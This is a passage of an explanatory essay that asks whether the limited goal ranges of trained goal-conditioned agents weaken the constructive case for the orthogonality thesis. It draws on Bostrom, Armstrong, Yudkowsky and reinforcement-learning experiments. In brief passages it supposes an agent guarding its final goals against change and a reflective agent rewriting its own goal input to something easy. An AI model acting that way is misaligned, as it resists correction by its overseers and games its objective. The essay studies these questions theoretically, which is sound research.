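# Whether limited goal ranges in trained agents weaken the constructive case for the orthogonality thesis

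## The orthogonality thesis and the agents built to support it

The orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and goals can vary independently in possible minds, so a very capable agent might pursue almost anything, however pointless it looks to people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where he argued that an agent of almost any intelligence could, at least in principle, have almost any final goal. A final goal is what an agent pursues for its own sake, as opposed to a subgoal, which it pursues as a means. One of Bostrom's examples is an artificial agent whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

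Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean instrumental rationality, which is skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. It doesn't include good judgement about which ends deserve pursuit. His example is a character from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way except when they will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but the man could still be an excellent planner and so count as intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

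The thesis serves mainly as a warning. If it is true, nobody can infer from an artificial agent's intelligence that the agent will behave morally.

### Versions of the thesis

Taken literally, the thesis is false, as its defenders admit. Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. An agent that wants to be much less efficient, for example, will not stay intelligent for long, and it is hard to see how it became intelligent in the first place. The paper also excludes goals that are too complex to handle. An agent cannot function as an intelligent being if a description of its goal takes up five planets' worth of material, or if it needs twenty years each time it checks what its goal is. The restricted thesis is that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal.

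Armstrong argues only about which combinations of intelligence and goals can exist, not that the two vary freely within one agent over time. For agents that people could build, he defends a looser claim, that high intelligence puts very little constraint on final goals. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* points out that readers easily take this as a claim about likelihood, as though a highly intelligent agent were about equally likely to have any goal. The thesis does not require that. Bostrom warns in a footnote that giving a superintelligent agent a chosen goal is not necessarily easy in practice just because it is logically possible.

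Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, distinguished a weak and a strong form of the thesis in Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an encyclopedia-style article. The weak form is that, for any tractable goal, there is some possible highly intelligent agent that pursues it. Making paperclips is a tractable goal because, if aliens offered people a fortune for each one, people would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many. Making the number of apples on a table both even and odd is an intractable goal. The strong form adds that such an agent involves no difficulty beyond that of working out how to achieve the goal. If a function U scores outcomes, the only hard thinking the agent must do is finding out which policies lead to high values of U.

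We can assess the strong form by comparing a mind that makes paperclips for pay with one that makes them for their own sake. Perhaps the devoted mind could keep its goal only by never noticing how pointless paperclips are. It would then be less capable than the hired mind, and the strong form would be false, though the weak form might still be true.

Recent critics tend to accept the weak form and dispute the strong one. In the 2026 essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, the pseudonymous writer lumpenspace accepts that a brilliant paperclip maker is possible but doubts that its goal would survive realistic training, competition and self-modification. In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor rejects the strong form, arguing that agents tend not to have separate parts for values and beliefs.

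For trained agents a further distinction is needed. The AI researcher Beren Millidge, in *Orthogonality is expensive*, separates orthogonality in design from orthogonality at runtime. Orthogonality in design means that for each goal, someone could build an agent that pursues it. Orthogonality at runtime means that one built agent can switch between arbitrary goals while operating. The two claims differ in the order of their parts:

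- Design: for every goal g, there is a possible agent that pursues g well.
- Runtime: there is a possible agent that, for every goal g, pursues g well when given g.

The runtime claim implies the design claim, since anyone with a fully switchable agent could set it to any goal and leave it there. The reverse does not follow, because being able to build an agent for any goal does not mean that a single agent can be switched between all of them. Bostrom, Armstrong and Yudkowsky all assert versions of the design claim. When a reader objected that design had always been the core of the thesis, Millidge accepted the point and wondered whether his own subject needed another name, such as "well factoredness".

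### The constructive argument

One way to defend the orthogonality thesis is with a constructive argument, which shows that a kind of agent is possible by describing or exhibiting one. The constructive argument for orthogonality has five premises.

1. Some possible agent consists of a part that specifies its goal and a remainder that predicts, plans and acts.
2. With at least one goal in place, this agent is highly intelligent.
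3. Any other tractable goal can take the place of the original one while the remainder stays fixed.
4. After the exchange, the agent pursues the new goal about as well as the difficulty of that goal allows.
5. The goal in place is the agent's final goal.

It follows that for every tractable goal, a highly intelligent agent with that final goal is possible, which is the weak form of the thesis. If the exchange adds no difficulty, the argument also supports the strong form.

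Most of the risk in the constructive argument lies in its claim that an agent stays competent when its goal is replaced. Replacing the goal is usually easy, but the agent may be unable to pursue the new one. For example, a satellite navigation device may accept an address in a country whose maps it lacks, then fail to plan the drive. Taylor objects to a different assumption, that an agent has a separable goal part. The argument partly withstands her objection because it needs only one agent with such a part, even if most agents lack one.

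### Three constructions

The most abstract candidate is AIXI, a mathematical definition of a reward-maximising agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. The agent begins with every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world it is in. It discards each hypothesis that conflicts with its observations and takes the action with the highest expected total reward across those that remain. Hutter argued in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) that no other agent can equal or better AIXI in all environments. Because AIXI's definition does not depend on what the reward is for, Armstrong pairs any measurable goal with a reward that is given when the world is as the goal requires, and obtains a supremely capable agent for that goal.

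Yudkowsky concedes in Arbital that AIXI-tl, a computable relative of AIXI, can pursue only functions of its own sensory data, such as a reward signal. Nobody could easily rework it to pursue the creation of huge diamonds in the outside world. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, have since widened the range of possible goals. Standard AIXI maximises the expected value of a weighted sum of rewards, E[γ₁r₁ + γ₂r₂ + …], where r₁ is the reward at the first step and γ₁ its weight. Wyeth and Hutter replace the sum with a utility function u, so that the agent maximises E[u], and they prove that an optimal policy exists for any continuous u. However, their utility functions still score histories of actions and observations, so two worlds that give the agent the same history get the same score, even if one contains more diamonds.

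A greater problem is that no computer can run AIXI. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter calls its incomputability the model's major drawback. Armstrong tries to address this with a thought experiment in which an AIXI-like designer must produce an agent that could exist in the real world and would serve some goal G. The designer would produce the most effective agent of that sort, and the agent would be physically possible even though its designer is not. This reasoning is sound, but it doesn't show that the most effective real-world agent for G would be highly intelligent, which is what a sceptic about G doubts. Armstrong replies that the sceptic must believe, among other things, that a highly motivated human society with vast resources and a million years to work on it would fail to build an efficient agent for G, which is hard to believe when G is a goal like making paperclips.

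A planner with a replaceable utility function comes closer to ordinary engineering. Its world model predicts what follows from each action in each situation, and its utility function scores the predicted outcomes. The planner itself is a search procedure that looks for the action a with the highest expected score:

Σ P(outcome | situation, a) × U(outcome), summed over the possible outcomes.

The goal appears only in U. An agent that wanted the opposite result could use the same probabilities P, because how many paperclips a course of action would yield is a question of fact. Armstrong calls the thesis trivially true for a design like this, since a programmer could substitute another utility function. Millidge likewise treats the world model, planner and reward function of such a system as parts that engineers can easily replace.

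The substitution works only to the extent that the world model contains the information the new goal requires. A route planner that stores distances but no gradients can switch from finding the shortest route to finding the one with the fewest turns, but it cannot find the flattest. Armstrong also concedes that many agents, including neural networks and humans, have no clear and separate utility function to replace. He therefore sets the easy case aside and looks for arguments that cover these harder cases.

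One of these leaves the inside of the intelligent system unchanged. An Oracle, in Armstrong's sense, is a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world, such as what would probably follow from a given policy. If someone connects an Oracle to a human-level agent with goal G, the agent can ask the Oracle what would result from each decision open to it and carry out the one that best accomplishes G. The combined system is a superintelligent agent with goal G, although the Oracle on its own need not have that goal. An engineer can change the combined system's goal by replacing the human-level agent and keeping the Oracle. Armstrong concludes that anyone who denies the thesis must also hold that Oracles are impossible to build. Only systems with certain goals would be able to predict consequences, and they would have to lose that ability when those goals changed.

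The conclusion does not quite follow. A human-level agent can choose only among the options it thinks to ask about, so much of the Oracle's foresight may go unused unless the Oracle also proposes plans. More important for trained systems, the Oracle must be accurate about whatever G concerns. If its accuracy varied with the subjects it was trained on, the combined system would be superintelligent at pursuing some goals and mediocre at pursuing others, because of gaps in the Oracle's knowledge.

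### Goal-conditioned policies

None of the three constructions has been built at the level of intelligence that the thesis concerns. A working machine would be better evidence, and reinforcement learning, which trains agents by reward, seems to supply one. In the simplest case, this training produces a policy, a learned rule that returns an action for each state of the world, and the policy serves a single goal. A goal-conditioned policy also takes the goal as an input. It is usually written π(action | state, goal), the probability of each action given the present state and the goal. A related function, the value function V(s, g), estimates how much reward an agent can expect from state s onward if it pursues goal g. Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Value Function Approximators*, trained neural networks to compute V(s, g) with a single set of learned weights for all states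 and goals.

One of Schaul and colleagues' test worlds was a grid of four rooms, in which the agent moves one square at a time north, south, east or west. They set aside the "thorny issue of where goals come from" and let each goal be a square to reach. Suppose that entering the goal square earns a reward of 1, and that each further step away cuts the value by a tenth. A square next to the goal then has a value of 1, a square two steps away 0.9, and a square three steps away 0.81. At each turn the agent moves to the neighbouring square with the highest value, until it is next to the goal and steps in. If the experimenter moves the goal to the opposite room, an agent on the same square with the same weights walks in a different direction, because the values now rise that way.

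On a very small scale, this looks like orthogonality at runtime, because the agent's behaviour changes to suit its goal while its learned weights stay fixed. A grid walker is far from highly intelligent, so it can support the thesis only as a model of how more capable agents might work.

This agent also differs from the planner with a replaceable utility function, in which a programmer writes U and the search procedure applies it directly. In one of the designs that Schaul and colleagues tested, part of the network turns the state into a list of numbers φ(s), another part turns the goal into a list ψ(g), and the output combines the two lists, for instance by multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. Training shapes both φ and ψ, so the goal reaches the rest of the system through a learned translation, and training doesn't guarantee that this translation will work for a goal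 unlike all the earlier ones. Schaul and colleagues did obtain useful values for some goals that they had left out of training.

The goals such an agent practises on depend partly on a technique called hindsight relabelling. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, explain it with the example of a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right, but would have been good if the net had stood further to the right. After a failed attempt, the training program stores the agent's steps a second time, replaces the original goal with an outcome the attempt did reach, and recalculates the reward. This is valid because the goal influences the agent's actions but not how the world responds to them. The technique is still in use, and *First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL* (2025) describes a version that picks the new goal from states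 later in the same episode.

Andrychowicz and colleagues tested relabelling by having an agent turn one string of bits into another, flipping a single bit at a time. With relabelling, the agent mastered strings of up to 50 bits, compared with at most 13 without it. There are about a thousand trillion strings of 50 bits, so the agent can have practised on only a tiny fraction of the targets it could reach. It did generalise to new goals, but these were the same kind of goal it had practised on, because the experimenters drew all targets evenly from the whole set of strings.

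Relabelling is also limited because the substitute goal is always something the agent has just reached. Every extra success is therefore for a reachable outcome, usually one that the agent's existing habits made likely. A goal that no attempt has achieved contributes only failures. An agent's training goal range is the set of goals it has practised, which can be narrower than the set of situations it has seen. For example, an agent may have crossed a room hundreds of times without ever practising stopping in the middle.

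### Goals given as input

The constructive argument also requires the replaceable goal to be a final goal, and it is not obvious that an input is one. Bostrom gives no test for this, but two of his remarks help. He suggests that a set of motivations may need to be functionally integrated with an agent's decision processes for the agent to "have" them. He also argues that an agent has reason to prevent changes to its final goals, since it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later, but will routinely change its subgoals as it learns more.

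An input goal is well integrated, because it enters into the choice of every action. It also passes Armstrong's rough behavioural test, by which an agent has a goal if it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions. A well-trained grid walker reaches g from anywhere in the four rooms. The walker does nothing to stop an experimenter from changing g, so it fails to protect its goal. That failure should not count for much, because Bostrom derives goal protection from an agent's reasoning about its own future, and a grid walker cannot reason about its future whatever its goal is.

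A more troubling possibility is that the walker's final goal might be to reach whatever square the input specifies. Training rewarded exactly that throughout, and on this reading g is only an instruction. Armstrong discusses a parallel case in which a person with a gun to the head will work hard at almost anything, but only as a subgoal of not being shot. His answer is to combine the threatened person and the gunman in one algorithm and treat the whole as the agent, whose final goal is then whatever the gunman demands. An engineer can do the same with the grid walker by fixing the input permanently at g and counting it as part of the machine. This leaves a policy π(action | state) that heads for g and has no input for specifying another goal.

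No observation of so simple a machine could show whether it pursues g or obeys an input that always specifies g. The difference might show in an agent that understood its own workings. If it wanted only to satisfy its input, it could have reason to change the input to something easy, but if g were its final goal, it would have reason to leave the input alone. Goal-conditioned policies are therefore fair evidence about whether one body of learned skill can serve many goals, but much weaker evidence about whether a reflective agent would adopt a goal from its input as a final goal.

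Trained agents are incomplete evidence even about skill. Their policies often perform poorly on goals unlike those they practised on, and Millidge links this inflexibility to the savings in computation that make learned policies attractive. Researchers have therefore built an agent that pursues g well for goals in its training goal range and perhaps for some others close by. The runtime claim covers every goal, while the design claim does not need one agent to serve them all. If the swap works only inside the training range, what does it show about the orthogonality thesis?

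## How trained agents perform on goals outside their training range

A goal can be new to a trained agent in more than one way. Suppose that a grid walker has practised reaching squares in three of its four rooms. An experimenter could then make any of these requests:

- A new place: the experimenter names a square in the fourth room.
- A longer route: the experimenter names a familiar square, but starts the walker much further from it than in any practice run. The goal is old and only the pairing of start and goal is new.
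- An inexpressible goal: the experimenter wants the walker to visit every room exactly once. The input accepts only the name of a square, so there is no way to enter the request.

When the new goals are places, interpolation is success on goals that lie among the training goals, and extrapolation is success on goals outside their range. Experiments also differ in whether the agent's situation is new as well as its goal. If the walker has never entered the fourth room, it has learned nothing about the room itself, so its failure there would be weak evidence about goals.

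### The 2015 test

Schaul and colleagues tested both interpolation and extrapolation. They gave their network the correct values for its training goals, so it did not have to explore, and then scored the resulting policy on a scale from 0% for random moves to 100% for the best possible play.

The interpolation test used a small grid room with deadly lava squares. Schaul and colleagues trained the network on a random half of the possible goals and tested it on the other half, where its value estimates were good enough to be useful. The test was easy because, if half of all squares are training goals, a held-out square with four open neighbours has about a 15 in 16 chance of being next to at least one of them. Schaul and colleagues attributed the success to the broad training set and to similar goals having similar features.

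To test extrapolation, Schaul and colleagues returned to the four-room grid and put all the training goals in three rooms and all the test goals in the fourth. Policy quality was 24%, plus or minus 8%, which is clearly better than random but far from optimal. The score falls with every step of delay, so it is not a success rate, and an agent that usually arrives by a roundabout path can also score badly. Schaul and colleagues describe their policy as likely to reach the test goals.

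They attach two conditions to this result. The network had already encountered the fourth room's states in training, though never as goals, and the parts of the network that process states and goals shared some early layers. What the network learned about a square as a state could therefore carry over to the same square as a goal. Without the shared layers, the part that processes goals would have had no training on the fourth room. The experiment is a cleaner test than most later ones because it restricted the range of goals without restricting the range of situations.

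Schaul and colleagues also measured how quickly the gap closes. In a lava world with three rooms, they continued training a network on goals it had not practised. It performed well after about 1,000 samples, whereas a network trained from scratch needed about 100,000. Much of what the first network had learned was evidently useful for the new goals, though it still needed some practice at them.

### New places for robot arms

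Later experiments have also tested robot arms on goals in new places. In *Equivariant Goal Conditioned Contrastive Reinforcement Learning*, Tangri, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a simulated arm that pushes a block to a target or picks it up and places it there. Their agents learn by comparing the states that followed an action with states picked at random. The experimenters set targets in only one quadrant of the workspace during training, but anywhere in the workspace during testing. These agents performed worse than agents that had trained over the whole workspace.

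The fall probably understates the difficulty of targets outside the training quadrant, because about a quarter of the test targets were inside it. The restriction also applied only to the targets that the experimenters commanded. The policy updates used random states from the agent's own experience as goals, and some of those may have been outside the quadrant.

Tangri and colleagues compared a standard agent with one that has rotational symmetry built into its network. If the whole scene rotates by 45 degrees, the second agent's movements rotate with it. This agent did better than the standard one on the new targets and varied less between training runs. For such an agent, a target in another quadrant is partly a rotated version of a problem from training, so how far a goal lies outside the training range depends on how the agent represents goals. The symmetric agent still did worse than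 the same kind of agent trained on the full range.

*Bilinear Flow Policy* (Jung, Sangeetha and colleagues, 2026) reports much fuller numbers. Its agents learn by imitating demonstrations, between 100 and 250 per simulated task, and receive each goal as a short list of numbers, such as a target's coordinates. The paper covers five simulated tasks in seven settings, including pushing a puck, stacking cubes and turning a pen in a robot hand. In the pushing task, for example, all the demonstrated targets lay up to 30 centimetres to one side of a centre line, and all the unseen targets lay up to 30 centimetres to the other side.

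The researchers compared a plain goal-conditioned policy with five methods intended to extrapolate, including their own. The table gives average success rates in per cent. "Positions" means the agent received the exact simulator state, and "images" means it had to work from camera images.

| Method | Positions, practised range | Positions, unseen goals | Images, practised range | Images, unseen goals |
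|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy | 93 | 43 | 91 | 30 |
| Prediction from the nearest demonstrations | 94 | 36 | 93 | 28 |
| Learned analogies between tasks | 89 | 34 | 71 | 6 |
| Hand-specified symmetry | 92 | 78 | 96 | 42 |
| Bilinear transduction | 96 | 86 | 96 | 58 |
| Bilinear Flow Policy | 98 | 96 | 97 | 79 |

When positions are given, all six methods score between 89% and 98% inside the practised range, but between 34% and 96% outside it. Success on familiar goals therefore barely predicts success on unfamiliar ones. The last two methods treat a new goal as a demonstrated one plus a difference, and their scores show that the range of achievable goals can be extended a long way without new demonstrations. A more expressive network does not have the same effect by itself. When Jung and colleagues gave one to the plain policy, its success on unseen goals dropped from 30% to 20%, while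 a version of their own method improved from 59% to 69%.

Distance also seems to matter. With positions given, the plain policy succeeded 80% of the time on a cube-lifting task whose unseen targets lay within 10 centimetres of the practised region along each axis, but only about 25% of the time when it had to carry a ball to targets up to 30 centimetres outside. The tasks differ in other respects, so this comparison is only suggestive, but Jung and colleagues also saw failures become more common on a real robot as they moved the target further from the demonstrations.

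The real robot performed two tasks. In one, it put a mug on a plate after training on 127 demonstrations with the plate confined to part of the table. In the other, it inserted a pipette into a test tube in a 32-hole rack after training on demonstrations that used only ten of the holes. The plain policy's average success rate fell from 85% on practised goals to 18% on unseen ones, while Bilinear Flow Policy reached 50% on unseen goals. Each figure comes from a single trained copy of the method, so the exact values are less reliable than the simulated ones, but a fall from 85% to 18% is too large to attribute to chance.

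The way the plain policy failed is more informative than how often it failed. It frequently failed to pick up the mug or the pipette at all, although these objects were in their usual places and only the destination had changed. Picking up the mug is the same task wherever the plate is, and the robot could do it reliably when the goal was familiar, so missing knowledge of the new region cannot fully explain the failures. The constructive argument assumes that the rest of the agent keeps its skill when the goal changes, but here an unfamiliar goal disrupted a skill that every goal requires.

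Part of the explanation might be that the plate appeared in an unfamiliar spot in the camera image, so the situation changed along with the goal. That cannot explain why the plain policy also lost more than half of its success in the experiments without cameras. But even without cameras, an arm moving towards a new target soon reaches positions absent from the demonstrations. Unlike Schaul and colleagues' grid, these experiments never fully separate new goals from new situations.

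Jung and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes compact descriptions of goals, and they leave images and language for future work. Subtracting one set of coordinates from another gives a meaningful difference, but it is much less clear what to subtract when one goal is to tidy the kitchen and the other is to make tea.

### Longer routes

A longer route requires a different skill, which researchers call stitching, because the agent may have practised every part of the route separately. In *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (2026), a task is familiar if one of the agents recorded in the training data tended to travel from that start to that goal. It requires stitching if the start and goal are connected only by combining several agents' journeys.

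Under ideal conditions stitching can be perfect, as Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, prove. Let d(s, g) be a measure of how far goal g is from state s, and suppose it obeys the triangle inequality

d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g)

for every waypoint w. The agent always takes the action that brings it closest to its goal by this measure. Suppose that it already acts optimally whenever the goal is nearer than some distance c. For a goal up to twice as far away, there is a waypoint within distance c that lies on a best route, and the best action towards the waypoint is also a best action towards the goal. The agent therefore acts optimally up to distance 2c. The same reasoning extends this to 4c, then 8c, and eventually to the whole space.

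The proof assumes that the agent has mastered short trips everywhere. If it has never practised stopping in the fourth room, the first step fails there, and so do the steps that depend on it. Myers and colleagues say explicitly that wholly unseen states are beyond the scope of their work. Their theorem shows how an agent can progress from near goals to far ones, but it gives no reason to expect success in a region where the agent has not practised.

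Real agents succeed less often each time the distance to the goal doubles. Myers and colleagues use η for the share of success that remains after a doubling. In a small maze, several standard learned agents had an η of about 0.5, and an agent whose network enforces the triangle inequality had about 0.8. If η stayed constant, at sixteen times the practised distance the standard agents would succeed about 6% of the time (0.5⁴) and the other agent about 41% (0.8⁴). The researchers also trained a simulated four-legged robot on goals at most 10 metres from its start and tested it on more distant ones. Some methods performed much better than others, but none generalised perfectly.

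*1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (2025) reports a similar test in a U-shaped maze. The agent trained only on starts and goals at most three units apart, then had to reach goals around the bend. A four-layer network reached only the easiest goal, four units away. A 16-layer network had moderate success, and a 64-layer network sometimes reached the hardest goal. In a related maze, the shallow network appeared to judge distance in a straight line, so it gave high values to positions next to the goal but on the wrong side of a wall. That error may matter little over short trips, which would explain why training didn't correct it.

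Besides adding layers, changing how the network measures distance can also help. *Outperforming 1000 Euclidean Layers With Hyperbolic Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) repeated the U-maze test with a network that measures distance in curved space, which suits branching routes better than flat space. With 16 layers, it beat the standard agent's average with 64. Both changes left the training pairs as short as before, so the improvement came from how the agent used them.

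These methods still fail in large mazes. In *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025), success dropped for every method as goals moved further away, and no method ever reached the distant goals in the largest maze, where a route could require joining ("stitching") about eight recorded journeys. These failures are hard to attribute to the goals themselves, because in a stitching test the agent knows the goal location but lacks a correct estimate of how to get there.

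### Goals given in words

Goals given as coordinates form a small goal space. Some robot policies instead take instructions in ordinary language, so a user can ask for almost anything. Each new instruction is a new point in a very large goal space.

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested three such policies in *When Vision Overrides Language*, each trained on a standard set of simulated household tasks. They kept the familiar scene layouts but changed the instruction to another task that was feasible there, for instance by naming an object that had previously been in the background. Most of the tests therefore changed the goal but kept the situation nearly the same, although one group of tests also introduced unfamiliar objects. The best policy, π0.5, succeeded on 96.9% of its trained tasks and 13.2% of the new ones. In 60.9% of the trials with a new instruction, it carried out the old task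 instead.

Part of the problem was that the policy had learned to recognise its task from the scene. With no instruction, π0.5 completed 51.7% of the trained tasks. Fang and colleagues took one group of new instructions and removed the object used in the old task from each scene. Success on the same instructions rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, still far below 96.9%. In many of the failed trials, the robot seems to have had the skill the new goal required but used a different one. A low score on a new goal can therefore mean either that the agent lacks the competence to do the task or that it did not follow the instruction.

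Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, studied how π0.5 fails. They ran 381 trials with changed instructions or object positions. The robot followed a familiar behaviour in 69% of trials, did what the change required or came close in 27%, and lost all coherence of movement in 4%. Typically it grasped cleanly and finished a task other than the one requested. With the fumbled mug, by contrast, the unfamiliar goal disrupted the movement itself.

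Chen and colleagues also shifted the limit. They raised a real robot's success from 3 trials in 40 to 35 in 40 by changing the training examples and how the policy learned from them, while keeping the total number of demonstrations fixed. The objects in these trials were in positions not seen in training, so the results are better evidence about new situations than about new goals.

*Unified Trajectory Matching Policy Optimization* (2026) reports more encouraging results on new goals. After training on 45 manipulation tasks, two robot policies succeeded on 69.9% and 59.3% of attempts at five tasks they had never practised. All fifty tasks belong to one benchmark, which limits how different the five new tasks can be from the others. Still, the scores suggest that learned skill is of some use beyond the exact goals of training.

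### Goals the input cannot express

None of these experiments could test an inexpressible goal, because the experimenter would have no way to give it to the agent. The form of the input determines whether a goal is inexpressible, regardless of how well the agent knows its surroundings.

The limitation extends beyond simple inputs. Most reinforcement learning specifies an objective with a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks cannot be specified this way. One example is visiting each room once when the state records only the agent's position, because the value of entering a room depends on whether the agent has already been there. An engineer can fix this case by adding a list of visited rooms to the state, but that changes what the agent perceives as well as its goal.

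Richer languages for specifying objectives help, but some can express goals that others cannot. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares 17 of them and identifies five that can each express a task the other four cannot. One of the five is linear temporal logic, which describes how events must follow one another in time. An engineer who used any one of the five to specify an agent's goals would be unable to express some goals.

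The orthogonality thesis covers all of these goals. Bostrom's sand-counting agent, for example, wants an accurate total, which can't be specified as a square on a grid or the position of a plate. The runtime claim therefore requires a single input format that can express every tractable goal. Under the design claim, engineers can give each agent an input format that suits its goal, but a new format usually means retraining part of the agent, whereas the constructive argument changes only the goal.

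Ordinary language comes closest to a universal format for specifying goals. A user can enter an instruction to count the grains of sand on a beach, and π0.5 will accept it like any other. But the policy must still pursue the goal, and it often returns to its old task even when asked only to pick up a different object from the same table.

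## The view that the thesis survives because it only says such agents can exist

Many defenders of the orthogonality thesis would say that these failures do not weaken it. The thesis is about which agents are possible, and a robot arm that cannot reach the far side of its table is only one agent. Defenders can base this answer on the logic of the thesis, the option of training a new agent for each goal, or the meaning of "intelligence".

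### One agent for every goal, or an agent for each

The runtime claim is that some possible agent can pursue every tractable goal well. The design claim is that for every tractable goal, there is a possible agent that pursues it well, though different goals may require different agents. Suppose the only tractable goals were making paperclips and counting sand, and the only possible agents were two specialists, each good at one of these tasks and hopeless at the other. The design claim would be true because each goal has an agent that pursues it well, but the runtime claim would be false because neither agent pursues both goals well.

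To refute the design claim, a critic must find a goal that no possible agent can pursue well. Testing one agent on many goals cannot show this, because a different agent might succeed where that one fails. The same experiments often produce such an agent, as when Tangri and colleagues' robot arms did better after training over the whole workspace. One agent's poor results do not refute the runtime claim either, since some other agent might be able to pursue every goal well.

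Yudkowsky's Arbital article defines the thesis as a claim about the whole space of possible minds, and says that particular architectures may not be orthogonal or may restrict the goals an agent can pursue. A reader of a summary of *Orthogonality is expensive* made the same point about Millidge's opening definition, saying that the familiar thesis has "the quantifiers the other way around".

The failures do remove a possible proof of the weak form of the thesis. A highly intelligent agent that could switch to any tractable goal would have established it, because the runtime claim implies the design claim. Without such an agent, defenders must support the design claim another way.

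How much confidence they should lose depends on what they expected. Suppose someone is 80% confident in the thesis and thinks that, if it is true, there is a 10% chance that researchers will ever train a fully switchable agent of high intelligence. If the thesis is false, there is no chance, because that agent would make it true. If researchers never succeed, this person's confidence should fall only slightly:

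(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 1) ≈ 78%.

Someone who had put the chance of success at 90% should lower their confidence in the thesis from 80% to about 29%. The numbers are invented, but they show why the same failure can greatly reduce one believer's confidence and barely change another's. So far researchers have failed only with particular designs, which is weaker evidence than the permanent failure in the example.

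### Possible and likely

The order of the quantifiers explains why some evidence cannot refute the thesis, but it gives no reason to believe the thesis. One traditional reason is the number of possible minds. Yudkowsky considers minds that take a million bits to describe. There are 2^1,000,000 of these, so a claim that some mind has a given property has that many chances to be true.

Yudkowsky recognises that arguing from the number of possible minds proves too much, because a sceptic could argue in the same way that some minds believe 2 + 2 = 5. Such minds may well exist, but they might be weak or otherwise defective, and the sceptic can suspect the same of a mind devoted to paperclips. Yudkowsky accepts in Arbital that, for someone not already persuaded, the size of the space of possible minds supports at best an "ultraweak" version of the thesis. The rest of the case needs arguments specific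 to goals, such as the argument that how to make many paperclips is a factual question any good reasoner could answer.

The 2022 post *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects more broadly that the thesis is safe only because it claims so little. Its author distinguishes two readings of the claim that high intelligence can go with almost any motive. It could mean that nobody knows of a law linking the two, which is too obvious to need an argument, or that no such law exists, which could turn out to be wrong. A law can exist even if every specific guess at it looks wildly improbable, as guesses at the law relating mass to gravitational force would have before physicists discovered it.

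The post argues that even if no law of this kind exists, the possibility of such agents has almost no bearing on which motives real AI systems will have. A commenter, borrowing an example from the researcher Ben Garfinkel, says that a car could in principle have any goal, but this hardly helps predict what cars will do.

People do seem to read more into the thesis than the claim that such agents can exist. When the post's author asked what it implies about intelligence and final goals, 14 of 16 respondents chose "no relationship or only an extremely weak relationship". With different wording, 10 of 13 chose options about theoretical possibility. The samples are tiny and the wording evidently affected the answers, so the polls show only that the confusion is easy to produce.

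Another commenter, Steven, accepts the modest version as the real thesis and denies that experts often take it to claim more. The case that AI will be hard to align with human interests then needs further premises. One is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will want many of the same means, such as resources. Steven illustrates the gap between possibility and likelihood with the 2^8,000,000 possible one-megabyte computer programs. Someone could ask what goals the intelligent ones have, but human programmers do not choose from that set at random.

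Evidence of limited goal ranges concerns the programs that training tends to produce, which are a tiny and unrepresentative part of the set of possible programs. One reader of *Orthogonality is expensive* suggests that foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data, can pursue any goal that is plausible given their training data, and so roughly any goal a human might have. A reader of the summary observes that goals and ability are closely linked in current deep learning systems, and speculates that an agent may have to give up part of its original goal to become more intelligent. Both suggestions are compatible with the weak form of the thesis. They would matter to someone predicting what AI developers will build, which the weak form does little to predict.

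### Training a new agent for each goal

A defender can offer something more concrete than an unknown mind somewhere in a vast space. If an agent handles a goal badly, engineers can train another agent for that goal. The claim behind this reply has its own order of quantifiers:

- Retraining: there is a training method T such that, for every goal g, the agent T(g) pursues g well.

This claim is weaker than the runtime claim and stronger than the design claim. A fully switchable agent would provide such a method, since engineers could copy it and fix the copy's input at g. The method would provide an agent for every goal, but it could exist even if none of the agents it produced were switchable.

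Armstrong needs even less than this, because his argument allows a different training method for each goal. He says that anyone who denies the thesis for some goal G must believe, among other things, that no pattern of reinforcement learning could train a highly efficient real-world intelligence to follow G, and that no evolutionary or environmental pressure could produce such an intelligence. He lists these beliefs to show how much follows from the basic claim that no efficient agent with goal G can exist.

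A critic would therefore have to rule out every reward scheme, every order of training tasks and every starting network. A failed goal swap falls far short of that, because it tests only one network, usually with no practice at the new goal. When Schaul and colleagues allowed practice, their network learned new goals from about a hundredth of the samples that an untrained network needed. This result counts against the critic, although the goals were grid squares, which are an easy case.

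Armstrong also suggests routes to stranger goals. Engineers could take an AI with humanlike goals, make those goals malleable and reinforce them in an extreme direction, for instance by rewarding a saintly AI for ever more saintly behaviour. They could also flip a few bits in a working agent. This would probably change its goal and make it less intelligent, but a process like evolution could then raise its intelligence again, probably undoing only part of the change in goal. These proposals are speculative, and Armstrong says his arguments make the thesis more likely for agents people could build but do not prove it.

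The retraining reply also loses part of the constructive argument, because retraining can change every weight in the network and not just the goal. Engineers might train a capable agent for each of a thousand goals without separating any goal from the skills used to pursue it. Those thousand agents would support the weak form, but none of them would show that an agent stays competent when someone replaces its goal.

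### Goals that are hard to train for

The retraining argument depends on the assumption that if an agent could pursue a goal, some kind of training could produce that agent. Some goals may be much harder to train for than to pursue, partly because an untrained agent may rarely succeed. Suppose a safe's twelve-digit combination is written on a card in the same room. An agent that can read will open the safe within a minute. An untrained agent that enters digits at random and is rewarded only when the door opens will need about a trillion attempts on average before it first succeeds, which would take about 32 years at a thousand attempts per second.

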